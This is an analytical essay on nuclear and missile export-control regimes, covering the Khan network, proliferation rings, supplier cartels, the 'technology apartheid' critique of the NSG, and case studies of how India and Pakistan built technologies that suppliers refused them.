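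In October 2003 the authorities stopped a German-owned ship, the BBC China, in the Italian port of Taranto and found parts for several thousand P-2 centrifuges. They missed the Turkish motors and converters, which were found only when the ship reached Tripoli in March 2004. By then Libya had renounced its nuclear weapons programme, and Khan had confessed. His network had been selling nuclear technology, or trying to, for at least 13 years, and 28 years had passed since he left the Netherlands.

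Braun and Chyba describe the network as private, but Khan ran a state laboratory. Pakistan blamed rogue individuals for the exports, and Gheorghe notes that experts doubt this. If Pakistan's government approved the sales, the supply from Khan's laboratory was leakage from a non-member state, as with the M-11. The firms and consultants in Europe, Turkey and South Africa would still count as private leakage from member states.

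Supplier governments have since extended controls to brokers and to goods in transit. In April 2004, two months after Khan's public confession, the UN Security Council adopted Resolution 1540, which requires every state to have export controls. It therefore covers states that had not joined the NSG, including Malaysia and the United Arab Emirates.

### Proliferation rings

Braun and Chyba call the trade in nuclear and missile technology among developing states a "proliferation ring". They distinguish first-tier suppliers, which are states in the nuclear clubs and the firms within them, from second-tier suppliers, which are all others. In a ring, each second-tier state swaps what it has for what it lacks.

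Their main example is an apparent barter of Pakistani centrifuge technology for North Korean missiles. North Korea wanted another route to a bomb because a 1994 agreement with the United States had frozen its plutonium production. Pakistan had centrifuges but was short of hard currency to pay for missiles. Khan's laboratory reportedly began sending North Korea centrifuge blueprints and components in 1998, the year Pakistan tested the Ghauri-1.

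Braun and Chyba warned that such rings, if left unchecked, would eventually make export controls irrelevant because buyers would no longer need anything from club members. Their own evidence suggests that this point was still some way off. Around 2001 North Korea wanted parts for about 4,000 centrifuges, enough to make uranium for one or two bombs a year. Its agents bought British-made aluminium tubes from a German company, using freight papers that named a Chinese aircraft manufacturer as the recipient. The authorities tracked the shipment and stopped it in Egypt. The ring had supplied the designs, but North Korea still needed first-tier materials to build at scale. Braun and Chyba credit the controls with catching the order, but note that North Korea had already made substantial progress by then.

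Fifteen years later, Gheorghe wrote that few buyers had dared to deal with suppliers outside the NSG, with North Korea and Iran as the exceptions. That is a much smaller trade than Braun and Chyba feared, but it offers limited reassurance because few states were seeking enrichment technology in those years, and North Korea and Iran were among the most determined.

### Competition and collusion among sellers

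According to Gheorghe, suppliers control nuclear exports less strictly when they compete than when they collude. When several countries want to sell reactors or enrichment plants, a buyer can play them off against each other to get a lower price and better equipment, and a seller that insists on strict inspections risks losing the order. The great powers try to stop this by organising sellers into what she calls a cartel, whose members follow the same rules on what to sell and on what terms. She argues that this is easiest when one great power dominates and hardest when several are intense rivals.

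India's early purchases fit the first half of the argument. In the 1950s Indian officials told American diplomats what the Soviet Union was offering and kept Britain informed about talks with France. In 1955 Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor. The design was better than the French one and came on terms that gave India more control.

By the time South Korea tried something similar in the 1970s, the United States was pressing the sellers. It persuaded France to withdraw its offer of a reprocessing plant in return for compensation. Canada threatened to withhold the reactors South Korea wanted, and Washington threatened to cut off funding for reactors it had already sold. South Korea began to back down in January 1976.

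To test the theory more broadly, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors and 254 enrichment or reprocessing plants. She then compared the trade with the number of states that acquired nuclear weapons:

| Period | Great powers | New nuclear-armed states |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1974 | Two, intense rivalry | 7 |
| 1975–1990 | Two, milder rivalry | 2 |
| 1991–2014 | One | 1, while South Africa disarmed |

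The pattern is what Gheorghe predicted, but other explanations fit it too. Early (2020), in *Article Review 136*, suggests that the NPT and the rules and norms that grew up around it could explain the decline. Suppliers may also have learned from experience. The United States had promoted nuclear exports before it understood the risks, and India's 1974 test was a shock. These causes are hard to separate with only three periods to compare. The first row also overstates the market's role, because Gheorghe's list of nuclear programmes the market helped leaves out the United States and Britain, two of the seven.

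The role she gives the NSG is also hard to reconcile with its history. She calls it highly effective in the late Cold War, yet it was dormant for most of that period. She also writes that a transfer does not happen if one member opposes it, but members have no veto over each other's licences. In South Korea's case, the pressure came directly from Washington and Ottawa. The evidence that competition helps buyers is therefore better than the evidence that the club itself restrained sellers.

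Gheorghe expects proliferation to increase as American dominance gives way to rivalry among several powers. She sees the first signs in the deadlock over admitting India and Pakistan to the NSG and in China's reactor sales. In 2020, Early thought it would take 10 to 20 years to find out whether she was right.

### Why the last seller matters

In an invented example, five countries can each supply the same enrichment plant, and they join a supplier club one by one. The lowest prices they would accept, in millions of dollars, are 100 for A, 110 for B, 130 for C, 160 for D and 200 for E. The buyer will pay up to 300. The sellers bid against each other, so the cheapest one still willing to sell wins the order at just under the next-cheapest seller's lowest price.

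| Sellers that refuse | Their share of past sales | Who sells | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | A | 110 |
| A | 40% | B | 130 |
| A, B | 70% | C | 160 |
| A, B, C | 85% | D | 200 |
| A, B, C, D | 95% | E | Up to 300 |
| All five | 100% | Nobody | No sale |

A club with 95% of the market can nearly triple the price of a plant, but the buyer still gets one unless E, which has the other 5%, also refuses to sell. A club's market share is therefore a poor measure of its ability to block a sale.

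As the club grows, the buyer's bargaining position weakens. Gheorghe calculates that a buyer with ten possible suppliers can choose four bidders in 210 ways, while a buyer with five suppliers can do so in only five. If only E is left outside the club, it could insist on inspections because the buyer would have no rival offer. If E shares the club's concerns, it can enforce many of the club's restrictions without joining.

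Other governments can also stop the sale without persuading E to join. E gains nothing by selling below 200 and the buyer will not pay more than 300, so the deal is worth 100 to the two of them together. If sanctions would cost them more than that, they should drop the deal. The United States used sanctions to put this kind of pressure on Chinese companies. The approach worked less well on North Korea, which had little legitimate trade to threaten.

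The example assumes that E can deliver the whole plant. In practice the last seller may offer only old or incomplete equipment, as Iran found when it bought surplus P-1 parts. The buyer then has to do more of the work itself.

### Outsiders that followed the rules

Some governments have adopted club rules without becoming members, usually in exchange for something. China made its missile pledges to get American sanctions lifted, and India agreed to follow the NSG guidelines as part of the deal that led to its waiver. In December 2003, after years of negotiations over sanctions, Libya promised to give up missiles that exceeded the MTCR's limits.

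The MTCR created a formal status for such states in 2014. A government that declares its adherence receives briefings on list changes, invitations to technical meetings and access to the chair, but Brockmann and Héau do not list a vote among the benefits. By the end of 2023, Estonia, Latvia, Cyprus and Kazakhstan had declared their adherence. The first three belong to the EU, whose common list already includes the MTCR's items, so their declarations required little of them. Kazakhstan was not bound by the EU list, and it was also the only state to have declared its adherence to the Australia Group.

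Many more governments have copied the lists without any declaration. Adopting a list that specialists already maintain is an easier way to comply with Resolution 1540 than writing one. American and European officials also encourage the practice through training and outreach. Most of these governments had little missile or enrichment technology to sell, but their controls can still catch goods passing through their ports.

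## The charge of technology apartheid

Some of the governments that apply the clubs' lists also call the clubs unjust. Pakistan has declared that it follows the NSG guidelines, yet at the United Nations it votes for resolutions against "undue" restrictions on trade in technology. Critics sometimes compare the system to apartheid, the racial order under which a white minority ruled South Africa. In full, their argument runs as follows:

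1. A few states, most of them rich, write the rules.
2. The states that have to live with the rules had no say in them.
3. The rules sort states by who they are, not by what they do.
4. The rules keep useful civilian technology from countries that need it.
5. The rules are therefore unjust, or at least do not bind states that never accepted them.

The parts of this argument come from different authors, who wanted different things.

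### Singh's essay

The best-known use of the word "apartheid" in this debate is in Jaswant Singh's *Against Nuclear Apartheid* (1998). Singh, then an adviser on defence and foreign affairs to India's prime minister, was defending the five nuclear tests India had carried out that May. He argued that the recognised nuclear powers meant to keep their weapons for good, since the members of the NPT had extended the treaty indefinitely in 1995. American weapons protected many other states, but not those in Africa and southern Asia. He called these unequal standards of security "a sort of international nuclear apartheid", and asked why deterrence should work for the West but not for India.

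Singh was writing about weapons, and he did not mention the NSG or ask for reactors. One of his complaints was that the existing rules were too lax, and on that point he wanted more technology denial. He wrote that Chinese nuclear and missile technology had reached Pakistan, and that nuclear powers faced no penalty for helping others to proliferate.

The 1996 treaty banning nuclear tests could not enter into force without India and 43 other named states. Singh also objected that the law of treaties forbids imposing obligations on a state that refuses to join.

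### The Non-Aligned Movement and the UN resolutions

The complaint about civilian technology comes mainly from the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of mostly developing states that stayed out of the Cold War blocs. It rests on Article IV of the NPT, which affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits the parties to the "fullest possible exchange" of equipment and information. As Maletta and colleagues describe the movement's statements, its members call limits on peaceful transfers discriminatory and want rules that all states negotiate together. They also say the treaty requires only full-scope safeguards, so suppliers should not use a broader reading to restrict peaceful trade. India belongs to the movement but has never joined the NPT, so it cannot claim rights under Article IV.

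In 2021 China took the complaint to the UN General Assembly with a resolution on "peaceful uses in the context of international security". The text linked Article IV to similar clauses in the treaties on chemical and biological weapons, and it expressed concern about export restrictions. The Assembly adopted it and two successors by growing margins:

| Year | For | Against | Abstaining | Share of yes and no votes in favour |
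|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 78 | 53 | 32 | 60% |
| 2022 | 94 | 53 | 28 | 64% |
| 2024 | 105 | 53 | 24 | 66% |

The number of states voting against never changed. Between 2021 and 2024 abstentions fell by 8 and the number of states voting rose by 19, so most of the growth in yes votes came from governments that had not voted in 2021. China had worked to win these votes, and at a summit in Beijing in September 2024 it and 53 African countries signed a declaration committing them to support the resolution.

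The General Assembly adopted a fourth resolution in early December 2026. In *外交部：中方提交和平利用科技决议得到国际社会广泛支持* (2026), a report on the earlier committee vote, the Chinese business outlet Yicai quotes a foreign ministry spokeswoman as saying that the text urges states to avoid restrictions that conflict with their international obligations. After the final vote, ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun condemned a "technology iron curtain" and mentioned AI, according to Yicai's *中国提交的决议再获高票通过 外交部：构筑“科技铁幕”不得人心* (2026). He said the resolution had again passed with strong support but gave no figures.

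China has asked less of the clubs over time. The 2022 resolution called for them to be open to "participation by all states", and China proposed that the Assembly negotiate a universal framework. The 2024 resolution called only for them to be "transparent and inclusive, in line with their respective mandates", and China's position paper that year no longer proposed a universal framework. But the 2024 resolution was harsher about governments acting alone, condemning "unilateral coercive measures that violate international law". China's main target by then was probably the United States and its partners, whose chip controls no club had adopted.

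### Who writes the rules

The NSG's members include Argentina, Brazil, China, Kazakhstan, Mexico and South Africa, so rich states do not write its rules alone. But every EU state is also a member, which gives the EU 27 of the 48 seats. The Zangger Committee, the older group that interprets the NPT's export article, has 39 members, with only one from Africa (South Africa) and one from Latin America (Argentina).

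The suppliers reply that others can join. The Zangger Committee, in an account reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), invites any NPT party that can supply trigger list items and will apply the committee's rules. Existing members decide on each candidate by consensus. But countries that only buy nuclear equipment do not qualify, and they have the most reason to complain that nobody consulted them.

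Buyers have a voice at the NPT's review conferences, and the Zangger Committee cites texts from these conferences as endorsements. In 1990 one of the conference's main committees urged all states to adopt the Zangger conditions when dealing with states outside the treaty. In 1995 a working group invited governments to consider applying them. Neither text became part of an agreed final declaration. The 2010 conference agreed a plan encouraging states to use "multilaterally negotiated and agreed guidelines" for their export controls. Supplier governments take this to mean the NSG's guidelines, but the phrase could equally describe the universal rules that the Non-Aligned Movement wants. The 2022 and 2026 conferences produced no agreed text; Jiji Press' *U.N. Panel Adopts Japan-Led Nuke Abolition Resolution* (2026) mentions the latest failure, in May.

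The clubs also explain their controls to outsiders through visits, seminars and published notes on each list change. The Zangger Committee limits its outreach programme to NPT parties and specifies that the programme "will not be a political dialogue". A visiting official can therefore ask what an entry on heavy water covers, but the programme is not meant for arguing that the entry is unfair.

Maletta and colleagues doubt that a UN body would do better, since it would presumably also need consensus and would struggle even more to keep up with technology. That is a good argument for leaving the control lists to specialists, because small technical entries change almost every year. The argument is weaker for the conditions of supply, such as full-scope safeguards, which are political choices. The NSG has changed these conditions only a few times since 1978, so a slower forum could have discussed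 them.

### Identity and conduct

Apartheid classified people by race, which they could not change, but a government can meet most club rules by changing its policy, as most states have done by accepting full-scope safeguards.

Singh's charge is accurate about one rule in the NPT. The treaty recognises as nuclear powers only states that tested a nuclear device before 1967, which favours China over India, and no state can now qualify through its conduct. The rule may still be justified, because the alternative, recognising each new nuclear state, would reward every successful weapons programme.

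The NSG's 2008 waiver for India gave the charge new support. After exempting one country by name, the NSG could no longer say that its rules applied equally to all, and Pakistan has complained of special treatment ever since.

Maletta and colleagues conclude that critics should direct much of the blame at individual states, which make the licensing decisions. But the no-undercut rule makes refusals partly collective. Their argument is more convincing for recent controls on chips and quantum computers, many of which the United States and its partners aimed at China outside any club.

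### What refusals cost civilian users

Suppliers reply that the legal right to peaceful nuclear technology is conditional. Article IV of the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires states to exercise it in line with their promises not to spread or acquire nuclear weapons. The United States argued in 2005 that a supplier may therefore judge whether a particular transfer serves those aims. Many states already buy on such conditions. The United States, for example, has 25 nuclear cooperation agreements covering 49 countries. The IAEA does not formally require full-scope safeguards for technical help in fields such as medicine and farming.

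France conceded part of the complaint in a 2004 paper. It argued that the right covers only non-sensitive items, but added that the NSG's rules on those items might need review so that they did not become "unduly stringent".

The NSG publishes no statistics on how often its members approve or refuse exports. A document its Argentine chair submitted in 2022 states that "few NPT parties" have been refused listed items, and that almost all refusals concerned states with uninspected nuclear programmes. Outsiders cannot check these claims because members exchange their refusal notices in confidence.

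The EU publishes totals for refused dual-use licences, with no separate figure for nuclear items. Its members refused 813 licences in 2022, for goods worth 0.04% of all EU exports to the rest of the world. The percentage is small partly because most exports need no licence.

Refusal figures also miss buyers who never apply. Suppose 100 laboratories want a listed machine, and the manufacturer tells 15 of them that a licence is unlikely. The other 85 apply and officials refuse one. The refusal rate is just over 1%, but 16 laboratories go without. (These numbers are invented, and nobody seems to have measured the real ones.)

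Studies of why civilian nuclear programmes fail offer another way to look for harm from export controls. Maletta and colleagues reviewed several studies of which countries succeed in building nuclear power. They found that these studies credit domestic politics and economics, along with shocks such as reactor accidents, and tend not to highlight export controls. This is only modest evidence that controls rarely determine whether a programme succeeds, because a study that didn't measure controls would be unlikely to find an effect. Studies of power stations also tell us little about how controls affect a hospital or university that wants a single instrument.

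The suppliers go further and claim that controls increase trade, because a company will sell more readily when the buyer's government guarantees peaceful use. Officials in some countries that recently adopted export controls have reported more high-technology trade afterwards, and recent studies of trade data find a correlation between the two. But it is unclear which causes which, since countries whose high-technology trade is already growing have more reason to adopt controls. The finding also concerns countries that adopted their own controls, while the complaint of technology apartheid comes from buyers subject to other countries' controls.

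Supplier clubs seem to have done little harm to NPT members, though the evidence is not conclusive. They did harm India, as its uranium imports after the 2008 waiver show, but India could have avoided that harm by accepting full-scope safeguards.

### Whether the rules bind outsiders

Singh's point about treaties does not apply to supplier clubs. The test ban treaty required ratification by a list of states that included India. The NSG guidelines cover when suppliers should sell. A buyer that is refused has broken no rule and has no obligation to the club that it could reject.

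The claim that the rules are unjust is harder to dismiss, and its strength depends on the buyer. Governments have no general duty to sell reactors, but NPT members promised one another the fullest possible exchange of peaceful nuclear technology. Egypt, which joined the treaty and renounced nuclear weapons, therefore has a better claim against suppliers than India had in 1998. Its claim would be strongest if a supplier refused it ordinary civilian equipment even though it had met all the treaty's safeguards conditions.

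### Whether the complainants mean it

South Asian critics doubted Singh's argument at the time. An article in the magazine Himal Southasian said that India's tests had nothing to do with "principled" reasons such as fighting nuclear apartheid. It pointed out that India's relations with China had improved over the previous decade, and that India had long called nuclear deterrence "abhorrent". Singh denied that the motive was electoral, arguing that one small explosion would have been enough to please voters, whereas India had tested a range of designs. Testing a range of designs fits a military motive well, but it does not show that India cared about equality among states.

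China's sincerity is open to similar doubt. China belongs to the NSG, whose rules it asks others to question, and has kept India out of the group. Several governments and commentators believe it sponsors the resolutions mainly to discredit American controls on chips. Some of its supporters have their own interests. Cuba and Iran have used the debates to attack sanctions, and Egypt rejects the additional protocol as a condition of cooperation.

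The complainants' motives don't settle whether the complaint is right. A government can make a fair point for selfish reasons, and many of the 53 states voting against the resolutions benefit from the present arrangement. But the motives help predict what would satisfy each complainant. China, for example, would gain little from the offer of a seat in a reformed NSG, because it is already a member.

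### Whether the complaint weakens compliance

Many states that vote for China's resolutions accept the NSG's guidelines, which is evidence against the idea that resentment leads governments to ignore the rules. Belarus, Kazakhstan, Russia and South Africa, all NSG members, voted for the resolutions in 2021, 2022 and 2024. So did Jordan, Namibia, Pakistan and the United Arab Emirates, which are not members but have each told the IAEA that they follow the guidelines. Brazil switched from abstaining to voting in favour in 2024, around the end of its term as the group's chair.

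States give up nothing by voting, and a declaration to the IAEA does not show how well customs officers do their work. Even so, control lists have spread while the complaint has grown louder. By 2015 the NSG's chair counted 79 UN members that had adopted nuclear control lists, more than the group's membership.

Resentment seems to matter more when suppliers add a new condition, such as requiring an additional protocol for all trigger list sales. Egypt has rejected such a condition at the UN, and Saudi Arabia objects to agreements outside the NPT that hinder developing countries. Their objections alone could not stop the NSG, but Brazil, which shares some of them, is a member and can block consensus.

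### India after admission

India is the best test of the charge because it later joined three of the four clubs. The clubs remained selective and the NPT kept its 1967 cutoff, so the main change was in India's own position. India could reasonably have dropped its objection after joining if it had objected only to its own exclusion, but Singh had asked for equal security for the whole world. India has not pressed that claim on Pakistan's behalf, and it wants the NSG to judge the two countries' applications separately.

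India's conduct also shows that complaining about the system and complying with it are only loosely connected. While India called the system discriminatory, it controlled its own exports carefully but evaded other countries' controls when buying. It needed foreign parts and had little wish to see other countries arm, which is enough to explain both habits. India now abstains on the UN resolutions, while Pakistan, still outside all four clubs, votes in favour.

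## Whether denial pushes states to build their own

India complained about foreign refusals, but it also built many of the things that other governments would not sell it. The Department of Atomic Energy's *Powering the Nation* (2005), an official Indian history, credits this self-reliance with cancelling out the effects of technology denial.

Indigenization means that a state develops for itself a technology it had sought to import. A supplier's refusal can cause this if the state would otherwise have kept buying. But many programmes start before any supplier refuses. A refusal may then speed up the work by bringing it money and attention, or delay it by cutting off parts and advice. It may also redirect the work towards a different technology.

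To tell these effects apart, we would have to know what the state would have built if suppliers had let it buy, which nobody can observe. A state allowed to import might still have built its own. In the 1970s France sold India the technology of its Viking rocket engine. According to the Indian magazine Frontline, about 35 Indian engineers spent 100 man-years in France on the project, and India then made its own version, the Vikas, for its main satellite launcher. The best evidence is usually what the state was planning before the refusal.

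| Programme | Domestic work began | Supplier withdrew or refused | Working product | Years from refusal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indian heavy-water reactors | 1967 | May 1974 | October 1980 | 6 |
| Indian cryogenic rocket engine | 1971, resumed 1982 | October 1993 | January 2014 | 20 |
| Indian PARAM supercomputer | 1988 | By 1988 | July 1991 | About 3 |
| Pakistani centrifuges | By 1976 | 1978 | Mid-1980s | About 7 |

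### India's heavy-water reactors

Canada designed India's first heavy-water power reactor, at Rajasthan, and supplied most of its main equipment. It also gave India the design information free, according to DiaNuke's *Exporting Disaster* (2016), a reprint of a 1996 report by Canadian anti-nuclear campaigners. The report puts Canadian government loans for the station's two reactors at $140 million or more.

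Canada suspended its nuclear assistance to India on 22 May 1974, four days after India's nuclear test. It formally ended cooperation in May 1976, after India had refused to allow inspections of any reactors except the two at Rajasthan. Indian engineers finished the second Rajasthan reactor themselves, and it started its first chain reaction in October 1980.

India had already chosen to build its own reactors before Canada withdrew, so the withdrawal did not cause the programme. In 1967 the Department of Atomic Energy took full responsibility for designing and building the next station, at Madras, and construction started in 1971. Indian firms were also making much of the equipment for the second Rajasthan reactor, and their share of the content rose from 55% in the first unit to 75% in the second.

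Denial probably slowed India's nuclear programme. The first Madras reactor took twelve and a half years from the start of construction to its first chain reaction in July 1983, according to the World Nuclear Association's *MADRAS 1*. According to a 2024 study for the Carnegie Endowment, there is much truth in the usual Indian complaint that sanctions caused long delays and cost overruns. Some of the delay would have happened anyway, because Indian companies were making many large nuclear components for the first time.

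India also went on importing what it could not make in sufficient quantity, most importantly heavy water. An Indian government audit of 1988 put domestic production from 1978 to 1986 at about 190 tons, while the country's four uninspected reactors needed 600. The Wisconsin Project is an American group that tracks weapons technology, and its *India Moves from Smuggling to Exporting Heavy Water* uses shipping papers and company audits to describe how India made up the difference. Between 1983 and 1989 a West German broker, Alfred Hempel, secretly arranged deliveries of at least 80 tons from the Soviet Union and 26.5 tons of Norwegian origin, as well as some from China. India denies this, but it had a motive for secrecy, since an open purchase would have required it to accept inspectors at the reactors. India also received more ordinary help, including special steel plates from Sweden and turbine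 designs and equipment repairs at Madras from Britain, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India*, a list of the country's nuclear suppliers.

The early Indian reactors performed badly. The operators reduced the power of both Madras units to 175 MW because of faults in their heat transport systems. Until 1995 Indian reactors used pressure tubes made of an alloy that Canada had abandoned because it grew brittle. But the first Rajasthan unit, the imported original, performed worse. It developed cracks in its end shields, which block radiation at the ends of the reactor vessel. Its operators cut its output to 100 MW, half of what Canada had designed it for, and it has not run since October 2004, as The Hindu reported.

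The Indian version improved with repetition. A 540 MW reactor at Tarapur started up in 2005, five years after builders first poured concrete, which was less than half the time Madras had taken. By the 1990s India was making enough heavy water to sell 100 tons to South Korea for nearly $23 million. On 30 November 2026 the fourth of a planned sixteen 700 MW reactors began its first chain reaction, according to IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality*. However, Ramana, D'Sa and Reddy found that power from a recent coal plant was cheaper than power from two Indian heavy-water reactors at realistic discount rates. They did not estimate what imported reactors would have cost.

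India's small breeder reactor at Kalpakkam shows how a refusal can redirect a project. India had adapted the design from a French reactor and expected France to supply the fuel, which contained highly enriched uranium. That supply fell through after India's 1974 nuclear test. The Department of Atomic Energy saw no sense in building an enrichment plant for one reactor, so its scientists developed a plutonium-rich carbide fuel that nobody had tried in a reactor. They had to test it in the new reactor itself, with 22 fuel assemblies instead of 65. The reactor started up in 1985, stayed at or below 1 MW until 1992, and had reached 17.4 MW by 2002, against a design power of 40 MW. The fuel lasted very well, and no pins failed.

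### The cryogenic rocket engine

A cryogenic engine burns liquid hydrogen, kept at about −253°C, with liquid oxygen, kept at about −183°C. The Indian Space Research Organisation (ISRO) wanted one for the top stage of a rocket that could put two-tonne communications satellites into high orbit.

In the late 1980s ISRO itself estimated that developing the engine without imported technology would take about 15 years, and that importing the technology would cut this to six. Japan refused to sell, and talks with the United States failed. France asked for Rs 1,000 crore (10 billion rupees), which India's finance ministry considered too expensive. In January 1991 the Soviet agency Glavkosmos agreed to supply two finished rocket stages and the technology to make more for Rs 235 crore, about $128 million.

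Complete rocket stages of this size belong to Category I of the MTCR, even when they are meant to launch satellites. In May 1992 the United States imposed two-year sanctions on both ISRO and Glavkosmos. It also offered Russia, which had inherited the contract, $400 million of work on the International Space Station and a share of the commercial launch market. Russia suspended the contract in October 1993, according to The Week's *The Indo-Soviet cryogenic engine deal and MTCR* (2026). Under the revised deal, India received seven finished stages but not the technology.

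ISRO's chairman, U. R. Rao, told reporters that India would have its own version by 1997, since the Russians had already handed over some drawings and data. According to Frontline's *Russian route* (2014), his colleagues privately said it would take at least ten years. In April 1994 the government approved a project to copy the Russian stage. The first engine caught fire 13.7 seconds into a test in February 2000. The stage passed a full-length ground test in November 2007 but failed on its first flight, in April 2010, when a fuel pump malfunctioned. On 5 January 2014 it put a satellite of almost two tonnes into its planned orbit.

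The refusal probably delayed India's engine by a decade or so. ISRO originally estimated that the import route would produce an engine around 1997, which implies a delay of about 17 years. But that six-year estimate was probably optimistic, because India's rocket did not make its first flight until April 2001, even with finished Russian stages.

India was responsible for some of the delay. ISRO had begun cryogenic work in 1971 and closed the project in 1974. Around that time a French company offered it cryogenic engine technology for Rs 1 crore, a thousandth of the later price, but ISRO declined because it wanted its engineers to concentrate on the Vikas. In November 1990 the government approved an Indian engine with 12 tonnes of thrust, but ISRO shelved the design after signing the Soviet contract two months later. When Russia withdrew, ISRO chose to copy the Russian engine, thinking this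 would be quicker and less risky. Copying it took about five years longer than ISRO had once expected to need to develop an engine on its own. No one can know whether the Indian design would have met that schedule, since ISRO stopped testing it at about 60% thrust.

A substantial part of the finished engine was home-grown. Indian firms built the hardware, and ISRO redesigned the igniters and the pressure regulation. But the layout was Russian, and ISRO bought the special materials from Russia before learning to make them. A German company built the liquid hydrogen plant, and Glavkosmos set up the fuelling plant at the launch site. In ground tests the Indian engine could deliver 27% more thrust than the Russian one. Only two of the six launches that used the Russian stages succeeded, though Indian booster rockets caused two of the four failures.

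The refusal did little to restrain Indian missiles. Frontline notes that ballistic missiles do not use cryogenic engines, and Ghoshal adds in *India's GSLV Mark III* that India already had long-range solid-fuel missiles and no reason to switch. The United States worried that India could apply to missiles what it learned about building and joining rocket stages. Even so, the main effect we can observe is on satellites.

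India still looks to Russia for engines that burn liquid oxygen with kerosene, another technology that ISRO worked on in the early 1970s and dropped. Business Today's *Game-changer for ISRO* described a Russian offer to transfer all the technology for one such engine, the RD-191M. The Week's *Russia may possibly fuel ISRO’s semi‑cryogenic rocket engines* (2026) argued that India should build the RD-191 under licence until its own engine is ready.

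### The PARAM supercomputer

In the 1980s India wanted to buy a supercomputer from the American company Cray. The United States would let India buy one for weather forecasting but blocked Cray machines for space and nuclear research, since nuclear weapon and missile designers also use such computers. In 1988 the Indian government founded the Centre for Development of Advanced Computing (C-DAC) to build an alternative. According to C-DAC's *Supercomputing in India*, the centre had three years and Rs 30 crore to build a machine with a peak speed of one gigaflop, or a billion calculations a second. C-DAC delivered the PARAM 8000 in July 1991.

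This is the clearest case of a refusal that caused a programme. The refusal also changed the kind of machine India built. Cray's computers relied on a few very fast custom processors. The PARAM divided each calculation among up to 256 ordinary processors, which India could buy. They came from the British company Inmos, and later models used chips from the American companies Intel and Sun. India designed how the processors worked together and wrote the software.

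The 256-processor machine sustained only 100 to 200 megaflops, a fifth or less of its one-gigaflop peak, because processors in a parallel machine lose time exchanging data. It was still a useful computer, but its peak speed made it look closer to the best foreign machines than it was.

Down To Earth's *High tech competition* (1993) reported that the project took Rs 37 crore and 300 person-years, and put the price of an advanced Cray at up to Rs 30 crore. So India spent more on its first machine than an import might have cost, but it could then make copies. By the time of Down To Earth's *Fray over Cray*, C-DAC had sold 30, and several other Indian institutes had built their own machines.

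President George H. W. Bush eased restrictions on supercomputer exports to India, Brazil and China in December 1990, seven months before C-DAC delivered the PARAM. When Cray later returned to the Indian market, the head of C-DAC, V. P. Bhatkar, accused the Americans of wanting to prevent an Indian industry from emerging. He had a commercial interest in this view, but the worry made sense because local builders had developed without competition from Cray and now faced it.

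### Pakistan's centrifuges

Pakistan was pursuing enriched uranium alongside plutonium before France cancelled the reprocessing plant it had promised to build at Chashma, so the cancellation does not appear to be why Pakistan turned to enrichment. The contract was still in place in 1976, when Abdul Qadeer Khan took charge of the laboratory at Kahuta that would build the centrifuges, according to the Nuclear Museum. *An end to the first 'easy' phase*, a study of the Chashma deal, reports that British officials found the first hints of secret purchases for an enrichment plant that same year.

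France withdrew gradually in 1978. That September it would not announce the cancellation for fear of a controversy at home, according to a cable summarised in US Embassy Vienna's *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978), and in November French civil engineers were still working at the site. Declassified papers published by the National Security Archive show that Pakistan then tried to finish the plant alone and had trouble making progress. The cancellation therefore seems to have left Kahuta as the faster of two existing routes, which would have given Pakistan more reason to spend money and talent there. It is hard to say how much this sped up Kahuta, since Pakistan has not published its budget.

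Most accounts date Pakistan's first weapons-grade uranium to the mid-1980s. Little of the technology was Pakistani, since Khan worked from the Dutch designs and his agents bought components and industrial equipment from European firms. But Pakistani engineers did the difficult work of assembling thousands of centrifuges and keeping them running. American officials did not realize until 1978 that Pakistan was building a centrifuge plant with dual-use imports. By then they expected export controls to delay the plant and raise its cost, but not to stop it.

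Kahuta was better suited to making a bomb than the French plant at Chashma. The IAEA had agreed in February 1976 to inspect Chashma, but no inspector had access to Kahuta. Similarly, India's two heavy-water reactors at Rajasthan were under inspection, but the Indian copies at Madras were not. Suppliers who cancel a sale therefore lose a source of information about the buyer. This is not a decisive argument for selling, because Pakistan would have learned from the French plant how to separate plutonium, inspected or not, and could have expelled the inspectors later. It was also building Kahuta while it still expected to get the French plant.

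### States that gave up or kept buying

Argentina gave up its Condor II, a ballistic missile meant to carry about 500 kg for roughly 1,000 km. The Argentine air force developed it in the 1980s with money from Egypt and Iraq and with components and engineers from West European companies. After 1987 those companies' governments applied the MTCR, which made the work harder to continue, and Egypt pulled out. Argentina was also suffering hyperinflation, and its president, Carlos Menem, wanted better relations with the United States, which pressed him to end the project. His government announced the cancellation in 1991, handed over the missile's components for destruction and joined the MTCR in 1993.

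Denial clearly helped end Argentina's programme, but we cannot separate its effect from those of a shortage of money and the change of president. Lack of skill was probably not the main obstacle, since Argentina had announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium. South Korea's reprocessing plans in the 1970s ended in a similar way. In both cases, the country applying the pressure had something the government wanted more than the weapon.

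Other states stayed dependent because another seller appeared. India's Tarapur reactors, which General Electric built, need enriched uranium. When the United States stopped supplying it, France took over in 1982. France stopped in 1994 because India would not accept full-scope safeguards, and China's first shipment arrived in January 1995, according to the Wisconsin Project's *India Nuclear Milestones*. Russia agreed to supply more in 2000. India kept importing fuel for Tarapur even though the chairman of its Atomic Energy Commission had said in 1987 that the country could enrich uranium to any level.

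Pakistan could build centrifuges but bought its power reactors from China. China agreed to supply the fuel for Chashma 3 and 4 and to lend most of their $1.9 billion cost over 20 years at low interest, according to the World Nuclear Association's *Nuclear Power in Pakistan*. Such terms gave Pakistan little reason to develop a reactor industry.

### When a domestic industry followed

The cases above are a poor sample for general conclusions, because three of the four successful programmes are Indian and we hear more about engines that flew than about projects that officials quietly closed. Still, the successes had several things in common.

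All four relied on technology that others had already made work. The Indian reactors followed a Canadian model, the rocket engine a Soviet one, and the centrifuges a European one. The PARAM's design was more original, but its processors were commercial products. Engineers who know that a machine works can concentrate on how to make it, and they can often get drawings or a working example. Canada and Russia had both shared part of the knowledge before they withdrew, so their refusals were weaker than if they had refused at the start. India's untested breeder fuel shows how slow the work can be without a model to copy.

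A secure budget mattered at least as much, because the first attempts failed so often. In 1995, two years after Russia withdrew, almost half of India's $330 million space budget went to the new satellite launcher, FlightGlobal reported. The government kept funding it through an explosion, a fire and a failed flight. The Condor II, by contrast, had depended partly on foreign money, which its backers could withdraw.

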